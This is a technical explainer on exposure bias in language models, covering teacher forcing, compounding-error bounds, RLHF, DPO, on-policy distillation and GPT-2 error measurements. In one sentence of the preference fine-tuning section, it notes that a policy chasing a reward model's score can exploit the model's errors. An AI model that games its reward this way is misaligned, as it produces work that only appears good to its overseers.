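# Exposure bias in language models and in preference fine-tuning

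## Background: how language models generate text and how they are trained

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything the model has already written. During much of its training, however, the preceding text comes from a dataset written by people or another model. Exposure bias is this mismatch between training and generation. A model trained only to continue good text may continue badly once its own output contains a mistake.

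In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whether 9677 is a prime number. GPT-4 wrongly answered that it was not and then, having to continue from that answer, gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. (The product is 9685.) In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor. Across three sets of such questions, it rejected 87% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately. If every training response about primes were correct, none would open with a mistaken "No", so the model would have no examples of how to continue well after that mistake.

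Zhang and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to stay consistent with the preceding text, and human text that opens with "No, it is not prime" usually goes on to name a factor. A perfect imitator of human writing might have done the same, so the example does not show that exposure bias was the cause.

Newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes correct their own mistakes, but how reliably they do so varies a lot. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct solutions that a model had written, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, and fed the rest back as the model's first reasoning step. With that step intact, the small model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished with the right answer 94.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the answer inside the step by 1 or 10, accuracy fell to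 28.5%. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 did far better in a similar test in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), where planted errors lowered the other models' accuracy by an average of 61.6 percentage points.

Those experiments inserted the error, whereas *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) used the model's own failures. The paper took Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition mathematics problems, cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, and had the model continue sixteen times from each point. In the plotted solutions, the model often reached the right answer from the early cuts, but past some point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low.

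### Tokens, prefixes and policies

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the response. The prefix at position $t$ is the prompt plus the response tokens so far, written $(x, y_{<t})$. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token after every prefix. Seen as a rule of this kind, it is a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, with the symbol $\pi$. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

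$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model gives the whole response a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. To generate text, a program samples a token from the model's next-token probabilities or takes the most probable one, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end marker.

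Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare text generation to a sequential decision problem in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. The prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the new state is the old prefix with the token added. A small change in the probability of an early token therefore changes which prefixes occur later. A source's prefix distribution is how often each prefix occurs in responses from that source. A dataset's prefix distribution is fixed, but the model's shifts whenever training changes the model.

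### Teacher forcing

Pretraining on large text collections and supervised fine-tuning on example responses both use the same basic loss. For a dataset $D$ of prompts and responses it is

$$L(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where every $y_{<t}$ comes from the dataset response. This is teacher forcing: the model predicts each next token after the true preceding tokens, whatever it would have written there itself.

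If a dataset response begins "Yes, 9677 is prime" and the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Yes" 0.3 as the first token, the loss at that position is $-\log 0.3$, about 1.2, and the update makes "Yes" more probable. At the second position, the training program supplies "Yes" as the preceding token regardless of the model's prediction, so the model gets no practice in what to write after "No". The large practical advantage of teacher forcing is that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) can process every position in parallel, because the whole response exists beforehand.

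Researchers in robotics and control call this procedure behaviour cloning, in which a learner imitates an expert's recorded actions in the situations the expert met. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, show that for a suitable choice of loss, the language-modelling and behaviour-cloning objectives differ only by a constant, so minimising either gives the same model.

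### Where the idea and the name come from

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) described the problem in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*. They studied an older kind of network, trained to caption images, parse sentences and recognise speech. The network received the true previous token during training but its own previous output in use. They argued that one wrong choice could give the network a prefix unlike those it was trained on, making further bad choices likely. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixed some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes.

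Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named this discrepancy "exposure bias" a few months later in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, because training exposes the model to the data and never to its own predictions. Both groups discussed the problem without presenting it as new, and cited earlier work on imitation learning and structured prediction, where a learner's own early decisions had caused the same problem.

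The term "exposure bias" was coined for an older generation of networks, but *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it for models that learn from another model's fixed outputs.

Exposure bias is the difference between the distribution of prefixes used to compute the training loss and the distribution of prefixes the model produces when it generates text. If a model matched the data's next-token probabilities exactly, sampling from it would produce the same distribution of prefixes as the data, and there would be no exposure bias. Real models don't match those probabilities exactly. The definition doesn't specify how much harm the difference causes, since a model might handle unfamiliar prefixes well, or whether errors grow with the length of a response.

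### Learning from preferences

Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write a good response. Comparing two responses is often easier, and preference data consist of such comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several models. Two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. The rejected response named Jacob Zuma, while the chosen response named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change.

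The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, is the usual way to turn such choices into numbers. It assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons only provide information about relative rewards.

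A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its output layer with one that returns a single number. They then adjust it to make $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ small across the dataset. With the reward model in hand, they train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

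that is, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of preference fine-tuning, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Liu and colleagues explain why anyone would pay that price: the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that chases its score without restraint can exploit its errors instead of improving.

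KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{c} P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of each outcome's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$. It is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. For example, if $P$ gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while $Q$ gives each 0.5, then $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ is about 0.37 and $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is about 0.51.

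The order also determines which distribution's text the divergence is averaged over. The penalty above compares the two policies on responses sampled from $\pi$. Teacher forcing corresponds to the reverse order, with the data distribution first, because minimising that divergence amounts to maximising the likelihood of the dataset's responses, as Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) note in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*.

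Reinforcement learning optimizes the objective by sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO) that trains the policy directly on pairs of a chosen and a rejected response, without a separate reward model. DPO is meant to optimize the same objective, but it samples no new responses during training.

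### Two separate questions about training

Ranzato and colleagues had a second objection to teacher forcing besides exposure bias. The loss was calculated one word at a time, whereas the people evaluating translations or summaries scored the whole output. The researchers' method addressed both problems by having the model generate complete outputs and rewarding it based on their scores. Reinforcement learning on language models still combines these two changes, training on the model's own outputs and scoring each output as a whole, which may be why people often conflate them.

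Training methods differ in where the prefixes come from and, separately, in where the training signal comes from. The signal indicates how the model should have continued, and it can be a dataset token, a teacher model's probabilities, a reward or a preference. Zhao and colleagues organise their survey of training methods around much the same distinction.

Distillation shows that the source of the prefixes and the kind of training signal can vary independently. In distillation, a student model, usually a smaller one, learns to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities. In Agarwal and colleagues' method, $\lambda$ sets the share of training responses that the student generates itself. At $\lambda = 0$ every response comes from a fixed dataset, and at $\lambda = 1$ the student generates them all. The teacher supplies probabilities at every token in both cases, so changing $\lambda$ changes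 the prefixes but not the kind of signal. A student trained at $\lambda = 0$ therefore has a teacher's guidance on every token and still suffers from exposure bias. Training on the student's own responses, called on-policy distillation, is now common. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it.

The table below compares five methods on both questions. A response is self-generated, or on-policy, if the model being trained produced it in its current or a very recent state. Dataset responses are off-policy. Offline training uses only a fixed dataset, while online training draws new responses as the model changes.

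| Method | Where the prefixes come from | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset responses | The dataset's next token, at every position |
| On-policy distillation | Self-generated responses | A teacher's next-token probabilities, at every position |
| Reinforcement learning | Self-generated responses | A reward, often one number for the whole response |
| Offline DPO | Fixed pairs of responses | A preference already in the dataset |
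| Online DPO | Self-generated pairs of responses | A new preference from a person, a reward model or another model |

The signal column does not show that some signals are much more detailed than others. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares reinforcement learning to playing chess without a coach, where you reach positions through your own play but learn only whether you won. It compares imitating a teacher's fixed outputs to watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach.

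The entry for offline DPO also covers a wide range of cases. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs come from the reference policy, so at the first training step they are samples from the model being trained. They become less representative of the model's outputs as the policy moves away from its starting point. Developers who reuse a public dataset may start with pairs that entirely different models generated, so the mismatch can exist from the beginning.

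In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that reinforcement learning from preferences typically scores new responses with a reward model trained on a fixed set of comparisons. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones in those comparisons. Even if the policy is trained on its own prefixes, a similar mismatch can therefore remain in the reward signal.

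## How small errors can accumulate when a model continues its own text

A model that gets one token in a hundred wrong might make a single error in a 100-token response, or it might make an early error and get every later token wrong. The teacher-forcing loss doesn't measure this difference, because training returns the model to the dataset's prefix after every prediction. In 2010, imitation learning researchers showed that the gap between the two cases can grow with the square of the length. Later work found that length does no harm under some conditions but does under others.

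### Teacher forcing as behaviour cloning

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) trained programs to play a racing game and Mario Bros. from game images paired with an expert's actions. If the expert always stays on the road, the training data has no examples of getting back onto it, so a program that drifts onto the grass has nothing to imitate.

In text, the state is the prefix and the action is the next token. The expert is whoever wrote the dataset, treated as a policy $\pi^*$, and each dataset response of $T$ tokens is one demonstration. Unlike in a game, the learner doesn't have to discover what its actions do, because each one just adds a token to the prefix.

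The two losses differ only by a constant, as Arora and colleagues showed, because the expected teacher-forcing loss at a single prefix $s$ splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\log\pi(a\mid s) = -\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)}\log\pi^*(a\mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the writer's unpredictability, which training can't change. The second is the difference between the model's distribution and the writer's. Teacher forcing therefore minimises that difference, averaged over the prefixes in the dataset, which is behaviour cloning with KL divergence as the measure of error. Sokolov (2018) makes the same connection for machine translation in the lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning*.

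### The classical argument

Suppose the expert has exactly one response to each prompt, so any other token is a mistake, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the model makes a mistake at step $t$ given the expert's prefix, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

Now let the model write on its own. Until its first mistake, its prefix is the same as the expert's and it pays what the expert pays. To make its first mistake at step $i$, it has to arrive there on the expert's prefix and then go wrong, which happens with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$. The chance of at least one mistake by step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_t$. After a mistake the training loss no longer constrains the model, but it can't lose more than 1 per step relative to the expert. Writing $J$ for the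 expected total cost and adding up the steps gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\varepsilon_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\varepsilon_i \;\le\; T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\varepsilon_i \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

The factor $T-i+1$ is the number of steps that a mistake at step $i$ can affect, so early mistakes can do the most harm. The extra cost can never exceed $T$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/T$.

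The low end of the range is $T\varepsilon$, the expected number of mistakes if they don't accumulate, that is, if the model makes mistakes on its own prefixes at the same rate as on the dataset's. Arora and colleagues write this as a lower bound, but a model could do better if its mistakes led it into easy text, where the next token is obvious.

Most prompts have more than one good response, so "mistake" needs a looser definition. The usual measure is the total variation distance between the expert's next-token distribution and the model's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the expert gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the model gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.4. When the two random draws are matched to agree as often as possible, this distance is the probability that the expert and the model choose different tokens, so the argument above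 still holds. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang et al., 2020) states the quadratic bound in this form.

### What happens after the first mistake

Whether the real cost is near $T\varepsilon$ or $T^2\varepsilon$ depends on whether the model recovers. Suppose that it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while its text is still correct, and that every step after the first mistake is also wrong. Step $t$ is then correct only if all steps up to $t$ were, so the expected number of wrong steps is

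$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big) \;=\; T - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 37, compared with 1 for a model that recovers immediately. Both models have the same error rate on the dataset's prefixes.

The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the expected number of wrong steps from about 4.9 to about 18.8, nearly four times as many. Doubling the length makes a first mistake about twice as likely, and that mistake makes about twice as many later steps wrong. The growth slows once most responses contain a mistake, because the number of wrong steps can't exceed the length of the response.

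Most models will be somewhere between never recovering and recovering immediately. A simple way to represent these cases is to assume that, after a mistake, the model has a chance $r$ of recovering at each step. The table shows the expected number of wrong steps when $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

| Chance of recovery per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (recovers at once) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
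| 0.1 | 8.4 | 17.4 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 28.7 | 75.9 | 476 |
| 0 (never recovers) | 37.2 | 114.3 | 901 |

Even a 10% chance of recovery per step makes the number of errors grow almost linearly with the length of the response. The model still makes about nine times as many errors as one that recovers at once, but the share of wrong steps levels off at $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon+r)$, about 9%.

The row with a recovery chance of 0.01 is an example by Kääriäinen that Sokolov works through. A program labels each item in a sequence as 0 or 1, and the correct labels are all the same. The program has learned to copy the previous label, which works well on the training data because it is right 99% of the time when the previous label is correct. When it runs on its own output, it copies wrong labels just as reliably and only returns to the correct label by making a second mistake. In the long run, half its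 labels are wrong.

Errors can do even more damage if they come early. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it. Sokolov gives an example with three states. The model makes a mistake at the first step with probability $T\varepsilon$, and makes no others while it stays in states the expert visits. Its average error on the expert's states is therefore $T\varepsilon / T = \varepsilon$. But a mistake at the first step sends it to a state the expert never visits, where it does the wrong thing every time. It then gets all $T$ steps wrong, so the expected number of mistakes is $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 10, about twice the 4.9 expected when mistakes are evenly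 spread. GPT-4's error about 9677 is somewhat similar, since it first wrongly answered "No" and then gave a false factorisation to defend that answer.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning wouldn't learn the bad policy in this example, because a single demonstration shows the right action in both states the expert visits. So the example proves that a policy with average error $\varepsilon$ can be this bad, but not that training will produce one.

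They then proved the stronger result that, with $N$ demonstrations and a finite set of $|S|$ states, every learning method has some problem on which its extra cost is at least of order $|S|T^2/N$. The demonstrations always miss some states, and in the problems they constructed, a learner that reaches one of those states has a constant chance of being lost for the rest of the run. The result holds even for learners that can ask the expert what to do in the states they reach, as in DAgger.

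It is unclear how much of this applies to text. The lower bound covers learners that aren't given the rule for how actions change the state, but in text generation that rule is known, since each action only appends a token. When the rule is known and the expert always acts the same way in a given state, Rajaraman and colleagues found a method whose error grows as $T^{3/2}$ instead of $T^2$. Their analysis also treats every state as unrelated to every other, whereas a language model is useful because it can handle prefixes it has never seen, and there are far too many possible prefixes for training to cover.

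Ross and colleagues show when the quadratic term goes away. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the model's average error is $\varepsilon$ on the states that it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$. When the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $T$. When mistakes can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic. A good writer could repair a mistaken "No" in one sentence, but that helps the model only if it has learned to do the same, and a low error rate on the dataset's prefixes is no evidence that it has.

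### KL divergence breaks the quadratic bound

The classical argument requires the loss at each step to be at most 1, but KL divergence, which teacher forcing minimises, has no upper limit. Arora and colleagues still use KL divergence as the per-step loss when they apply the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound to language models and measure error growth in GPT-2.

A two-token example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the expert always opens with "Yes", while the model opens with "Yes" 99% of the time and "No" 1% of the time. After "Yes", the two agree exactly. On the expert's prefixes, the KL divergence is about 0.01 at the first token and 0 at the second, an average of $\varepsilon = 0.005$, so $T^2\varepsilon$ is about 0.02. After "No", suppose the expert would write some corrective word with probability 0.9, but the model gives that word a probability of one in a million. The divergence there is about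 12. The model reaches that prefix 1% of the time, so the expected total divergence on its own prefixes is about $0.01 + 0.01 \times 12 = 0.13$, more than six times the supposed maximum of 0.02.

One fix is to convert KL divergence into total variation distance, which can't exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, but the square root makes the resulting bound weak when errors are small. A KL divergence of 0.0002 per token allows a total variation distance of up to 0.01. Over 100 tokens, the quadratic bound is then 100, the same as if every token were wrong.

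It works much better to convert once, for the whole response. Because log-probabilities add up along a response, the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole responses and the model's equals the sum of the per-token divergences on the expert's prefixes. In the same example the sum is $100 \times 0.0002 = 0.02$, so the two distributions over whole responses are at most $\sqrt{0.02/2} = 0.1$ apart in total variation. If each response is scored from 0 to 1, the model's average score can be at most 0.1 below the expert's. This bound needs no assumption about recovery, because the log loss on the expert's prefixes already accounts for the entire response.

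### When longer responses need not be worse

That bound still grows with length, in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, if the error per token stays the same. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that under certain conditions it doesn't have to grow. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) restate the result for language models in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

It uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are:

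$$D_H^2(P,Q) = \sum_{y}\Big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\Big)^2$$

Here $y$ ranges over whole responses. The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no outcome in common. For the two-token example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.5 and 0.5, the squared distance is about 0.21, so the distance is about 0.46, slightly above the total variation distance of 0.4. The distance is never below the total variation distance, and unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when one distribution gives an outcome zero probability.

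Let $\Pi$ be the model class, the set of all policies that training could produce, and let $n$ be the number of dataset responses. If $\Pi$ contains the expert, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model $\hat\pi$ that minimises the log loss satisfies

$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $P^\pi$ is the distribution of responses that $\pi$ writes on its own. For any score between 0 and 1 on the whole response, the model's average score is then at most $D_H$ below the expert's. The length $T$ appears nowhere. With a million candidate policies, 100,000 dataset responses and $\delta = 0.05$, the squared distance is at most 0.00034 and the score gap at most about 0.018, whether the responses have ten tokens or ten thousand.

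This result is compatible with the classical one because the two hold different things constant. The classical bound assumes that the error per token stays fixed as the response gets longer. Foster and colleagues fix the number of training responses, and longer responses contain more tokens to learn from. Their guarantee limits the error of the whole response, so as responses get longer, the average error per token has to shrink roughly in proportion.

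Each of the assumptions does real work:

- The log loss makes training equivalent to choosing the policy under which the whole dataset is most probable. Foster and colleagues found that the squared error and the plain count of wrong tokens have a worse dependence on length, even when the class contains the expert.
- Because the class contains the expert, some candidate has no error at any position, and enough data will single out that candidate or one very close to it.
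- The score for the whole response has a fixed maximum. If each token could earn up to one point, the possible loss would be $T$ times larger and would grow with length again.

The size of the class must not grow with length either. That is plausible for a transformer, which uses the same parameters at every position, but a separate set of parameters for each position would make $\log|\Pi|$ grow with $T$. Real networks have infinitely many possible parameter settings, so the theory replaces the count with a measure of the class's complexity. For a simplified class of language models with $d$ parameters, Rohatgi and colleagues give a bound of order $d/n$ on the squared distance. A network with billions of parameters would need an enormous number of responses before this bound was informative about its quality. The result is more useful for showing that length and teacher forcing are not enough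 by themselves to make errors accumulate.

Using discrete tokens also helps limit compounding errors. *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2025) notes that these errors appear less severe when states and actions are discrete, and that behaviour cloning then does at most quadratically worse in execution than in training.

### When the model class does not contain the expert

No one expects a language model to be able to represent human writing exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, which statisticians call misspecification. It also arises when a small student model learns from a larger teacher that it can't fully copy. They ask how close the trained model gets to the expert compared with the best policy available in the class, and write the answer as a factor $C$:

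$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; C\cdot\min_{\pi\in\Pi}D_H^2\big(P^{\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big) + \text{(an error that vanishes with more data)}$$

If $C$ is a constant, length does harm only through the limits of the class itself. For next-token prediction with the log loss, they found that $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. In their example, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is at most some small number, while the policy that training selects has a squared distance of order $T$ times that number, capped at the maximum possible distance. More data doesn't help, because training converges on the wrong policy.

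The log loss can do this because it penalizes very small probabilities heavily. Suppose that one response in 10,000 in the dataset is unusual, and that the class contains just two policies. Policy A writes all the ordinary responses correctly but gives each token of the unusual ones only a thousandth of the probability it should have. Policy B handles everything correctly except the first token, which it gets wrong 40% of the time. A is clearly better. But its extra loss is about 6.9 per token of an unusual response, which averages $0.0001 \times 6.9 \times T$ over a dataset of responses $T$ tokens long. B's extra loss is about 0.51 per response at any length. For responses longer than about 740 tokens, A's loss is higher, so training selects B.

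Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the expert's probability for a token is never more than $W$ times the model's, $C$ is at most of order $T\log W$, apart from a factor that depends on the required confidence. In the example, $W$ is 1,000. When the expert is a teacher model whose probabilities are available, they can mix a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. No token can then produce an enormous loss, which removes the dependence on $W$ but leaves the factor of $T$.

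The factor of $T$ can be avoided in principle. A procedure called the $\rho$-estimator compares policies using the ratio of the probabilities they give to a whole response, and passes that ratio through a function that stays between −1 and 1. This limits how much one odd response can count against a policy, so $C$ is a constant. The procedure needs only the existing dataset, with no new samples from the model or further access to the expert. However, it has to search for the policy that does best against its strongest rival in the class, and nobody has a practical way to do that for large networks.

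Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that for any method that adds up separate losses for each token, there is a problem on which $C$ grows at least linearly with length. This applies even to some methods that train on the learner's own states, such as Ross and Bagnell's forward training, which fits a separate policy for each step using the states that the earlier policies lead to. Changing the source of the prefixes is therefore not guaranteed to prevent this growth when the model can't represent the expert.

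I would not read too much into that last theorem, however, if the question is about today's models.

Its construction requires a class with separate parameters for each position, unlike a transformer. It also requires the best policy in that class to have a squared distance of only $2^{-T}$ from the expert, which is tiny for long responses. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and leave a stronger construction as an open question. The linear growth for the ordinary log loss doesn't depend on such a small mismatch.

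A milder kind of misspecification does not cause this harm. Foster and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the best policy in the class is close to the expert in $\chi^2$ divergence, which becomes huge when a policy gives far too little probability to something the expert writes. Policy A is very far from the expert by this measure. Whether the best policies in the class give almost no probability to some real text therefore matters more than whether the class contains the expert exactly.

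Researchers are still studying this problem. A March 2026 tutorial, *Foundations of Behavior Cloning*, focuses on how errors can grow with the number of steps, and covers both language models and robotics.

### Must accuracy decay exponentially with length?

A popular argument holds that language models can't produce long correct answers. If each token independently has a probability $e$ of being wrong, a response of $T$ tokens is entirely correct with probability $(1-e)^T$. At $e = 0.01$, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Rohatgi and colleagues list the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that error amplification is a fundamental limitation of next-token prediction.

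The arithmetic is correct, but it has little to do with exposure bias. Until the first mistake, the model is continuing correct text, so the chance of a response without any mistakes depends only on how the model behaves on correct prefixes. Exposure bias affects what happens after the first mistake. If errors were independent, a mistake would not make later ones more likely, and the expected number of wrong tokens would be $Te$, the same as without accumulation.

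Errors are not independent when some prompts are harder than others. Suppose a model never errs on 90% of prompts and errs on 10% of tokens for the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per token, but about 90% of its 100-token responses are perfect, compared with the 37% that the formula predicts. For a given average error rate, such differences between prompts can only raise the share of perfect responses above the formula's prediction.

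The error rate also needn't be the same at every position. Even if errors aren't independent, the chance of a perfect response is the product of $(1-e_t)$ over all positions, where $e_t$ is the chance of a mistake at position $t$ given that everything before it is correct. This product shrinks exponentially only if the $e_t$ stay above some fixed level. Many tokens just finish a word or phrase that earlier tokens have determined. If only ten tokens in a response involve a real choice, each with a 1% chance of error, and the others are certain to be correct, the response is perfect about 90% of the time, regardless of its length.

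Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, exponential decay is impossible for a model with enough data. If each prompt has one correct response, the chance of any mistake is at most the squared Hellinger distance. In the example with 100,000 responses, this limit was 0.034% at every length.

Finally, the argument treats a response with one wrong token as a failure. This is reasonable for a program that prints a single number and cannot check it. But a model that corrects a wrong step in its working can still reach the right answer, as the models that Liao and colleagues tested sometimes did after a planted error.

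Exponential decay still describes tasks fairly well when they have many steps of similar difficulty, every step has to be right, and the model doesn't check or repair its work. This applies to copying a very long list of random digits without error, but not to writing a proof that the model can revise, or to writing an essay.

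## What measurements say about exposure bias in language models

In 2019 and 2022, two groups of researchers tested whether language models do worse when continuing their own text than when continuing someone else's. One found almost no difference, and the other found that errors accumulate. More recent experiments deliberately put errors into a model's context. These errors usually hurt performance, but how much depends on the model, the task and whether the model reasons before it answers.

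### What a measurement has to compare

The loss on held-out text measures how well a model predicts the next token after prefixes from the dataset. To measure exposure bias, a researcher also has to measure how well the model predicts after its own prefixes, and compare the two. A model that is equally bad in both cases has a high error rate but no exposure bias. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) mentions the extreme case of a model that picks each word without regard to the words before it. Such a model writes nonsense, but a test that compares the two cases would find no exposure bias.

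He and colleagues also construct a model whose error is much larger on its own prefixes than on dataset prefixes. The dataset contains the texts AA, AB, BA and BB in equal proportions. The model's next-letter probabilities are exactly right after B but off by 0.4 in total variation distance after A. Half of the dataset's texts start with A, so the average error on dataset prefixes is 0.2. The model starts 90% of its own texts with A, so its average error on its own prefixes is 0.36, or 1.8 times as high. They doubt that teacher forcing would produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after B has probably seen more texts that start with B, and should then write more of them too.

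It is hard to score what a model writes after its own prefixes because the dataset has no continuations for them. Researchers have used a second model in place of the human writer, asked people for ratings, or chosen tasks where a program can calculate the right answer.

### Excess errors in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues gave the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model continued each passage up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on WikiText-103, as an approximate oracle, treating its next-token probabilities as the correct ones. They measured the error at each position as the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the first model's.

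Let $\varepsilon_{\le l}$ be the average error per token on the dataset's prefixes up to length $l$, and $R_{\le l}$ the total error on GPT-2's own prefixes. Without accumulation, $R_{\le l}$ would be $l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}$, so the excess is

$$\text{excess}(l) = \frac{R_{\le l} - l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}}{l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}} \times 100\%$$

For example, a model with an average error of 0.5 per token on dataset prefixes should have a total error of 200 after 400 tokens. If its total error on its own prefixes is 300, the excess is 50%. Dividing by $l\,\varepsilon_{\le l}$ separates exposure bias from ordinary error, since a model that is equally inaccurate on both kinds of prefix has no excess.

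Arora and colleagues found that the total error grew "near-quadratically" with length and the excess grew almost linearly. The excess depended on the decoding method, the rule for choosing a token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while beam search tracks several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one. Sampling at temperature 1 uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. Top-k sampling draws from only the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to $p$.

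| Decoding method | Excess errors | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 60.96% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 69.72% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39.37% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.16 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35.37% | 0.17 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 48.71% | 0.22 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 |

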